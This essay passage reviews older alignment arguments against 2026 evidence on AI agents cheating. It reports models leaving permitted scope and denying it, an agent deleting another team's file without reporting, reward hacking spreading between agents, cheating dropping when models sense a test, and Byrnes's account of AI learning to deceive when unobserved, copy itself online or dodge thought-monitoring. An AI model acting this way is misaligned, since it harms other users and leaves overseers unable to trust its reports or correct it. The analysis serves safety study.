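Tests of agents on real tasks provide more direct evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute gave five models cybersecurity exercises with rules about what was in scope. The institute never prompted the models to cheat, and it counted them as cheating if they left that scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. Another language model read each agent's reasoning and actions to find violations, but it may have missed some, so the resulting rates are lower limits. All five models cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

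Some of the models broke rules they had just recognized. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives examples in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a prohibited action and then took it, and Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself. These cases support MIRI's distinction between knowing and caring, but they don't show that the models cared only about the task, since the models may have followed the rules on other occasions.

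By December 2026, many models could be compared on the same test. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios are set in 11 environments and each variant runs five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The table combines figures from the tracker's front page and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

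| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

All eight models could almost certainly explain why deleting a colleague's file is wrong. If so, the differences in their conduct come mostly from something other than moral knowledge, presumably training. The table is therefore evidence against inferring good conduct from good answers, but it also suggests that developers can improve conduct a great deal.

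A model may score low partly because it recognizes tests. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's models in an environment that tempted them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but the rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. These results come from one environment, and peralice calls them very tentative. The choice of scenarios evidently matters a lot too. On peralice's own benchmark, which was still in development, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although Gray Swan scored the two equally.

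Agents also copy one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 20,111 agents built on six frontier models worked on tasks with a shared record of submissions. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Among those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record.

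Cheating still spread after an AI reviewer had rejected one agent's cheat, with 34% of agents cheating. This complicates Shah's hope that people could keep AI within limits by objecting to each violation, because seeing an objection didn't reliably discourage these agents from cheating. A person who corrects one agent may need to keep the others from seeing what it did.

### Rewards that depend on being seen

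Steven Byrnes, who proposed an oracle in the comments on Shah's essay, expects trouble from AI that learns mostly from rewards. In *Reward Function Design* he mainly discusses a future AI that learns continuously from experience, somewhat as the brain does. But he thinks his argument applies equally to language models if most of their competence comes to rely on reinforcement learning.

Byrnes worries mainly about reward functions that depend only on what an observer can see, which he says include almost all of those in use. Under such a function, a penalty for lying is a penalty for getting caught. Suppose the café's AI earns 10 for filling the tables honestly and 15 if it posts fake reviews, but loses 20 whenever someone notices them. Fake reviews earn 15 − 20p on average, where p is the chance of being noticed, which is more than honesty earns whenever p is below 25%. An AI that learns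 well from these rewards will learn to judge when someone is likely to notice.

An AI can also learn the wrong thing from a correct reward. The systems Byrnes has in mind choose plans using a learned estimate of the reward, and that estimate may be wrong about a plan they have never tried. Usually the AI tries the plan, gets a poor reward and corrects the estimate. But if the plan is to copy itself onto the internet or edit its own reward function, the correction comes too late. People similarly avoid an addictive drug, even though their brains would reward them for taking it, because they don't want to become someone who needs it.

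Byrnes sees a tension between the two problems. The longer an AI keeps learning from a flawed reward, the more precisely it fits the flaws, but if engineers stop the learning early, it keeps whatever mistakes it has made so far. He has no solution, but he thinks human social instincts show that a better kind of reward is possible. Someone who imagines a friend's approval feels a little pride at once, even if the friend will never find out. This reward depends on what the person is thinking, so engineers would have to read an AI's thoughts reliably to build the equivalent. A commenter worried that the AI might learn to think in ways that avoid penalties, and Byrnes agreed that this was a real concern.

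The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Fable 5.2's response to the line about a benchmark looks like the sensitivity to observation that Byrnes predicts. InternetUA also mentions research Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehavior. But Byrnes's argument suggests that a capable system trained heavily on visible results should cheat when it can get away with it, and GPT-6.2 Astra rarely did so in Gray Swan's test. Either its training avoided the problem for tasks like these, or the model detected that it was being tested.

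### Which of the 2018 claims still hold

Language models weaken the series' pessimism about mistake models more than they weaken its other arguments. Shah had known of no work that tried to resolve conflicts between what people say and what they do. A language model has to resolve such a conflict whenever it advises someone who keeps breaking a resolution. It does so imperfectly and without a theory, but that may be enough for limited tasks.

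This helps Shah's own proposals more than it hurts them. An assistant that follows instructions with common sense was only a sketch in January 2019. A year after his essay, Barnett restated his main point as a claim about such assistants. He said people around 2015 had feared a machine that would pursue a flawed goal to its extreme, whereas language models usually do what the user intends. That is evidence in favor of building systems that learn limited goals and follow instructions, but it doesn't make it safe to extract a utility function from a language model and maximize it.

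Large language models don't change the mathematical results. A model still needs assumptions to infer values, even if it gets those assumptions from human writing, and Shah's method of constructing a utility function to fit any behavior applies to a language model as well as to a twitching robot. Byrnes accepts Shah's proof, but joins Yudkowsky in criticizing anyone who concludes that powerful AI need never care about the distant future. He would combine preferences about the distant future with preferences about how a plan unfolds. For example, an AI could favor plans that lead to many paperclips and also fit the idea that people *remain* in control. A plan that took control away from people and returned it at the end would fail the second condition.

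Much of the first chapter assumes unlimited data and computing power, so it was not about systems like GPT-4. Even the more practical essay on inverse reinforcement learning supposes that an AI can perfectly maximize whatever utility function it ends up with, as Shah explains in *What is ambitious value learning?* Barnett asks only for a function as good as an ordinary person's judgment, while Shah was asking for one that would still be right after a machine far more capable than any person had searched for its highest score.
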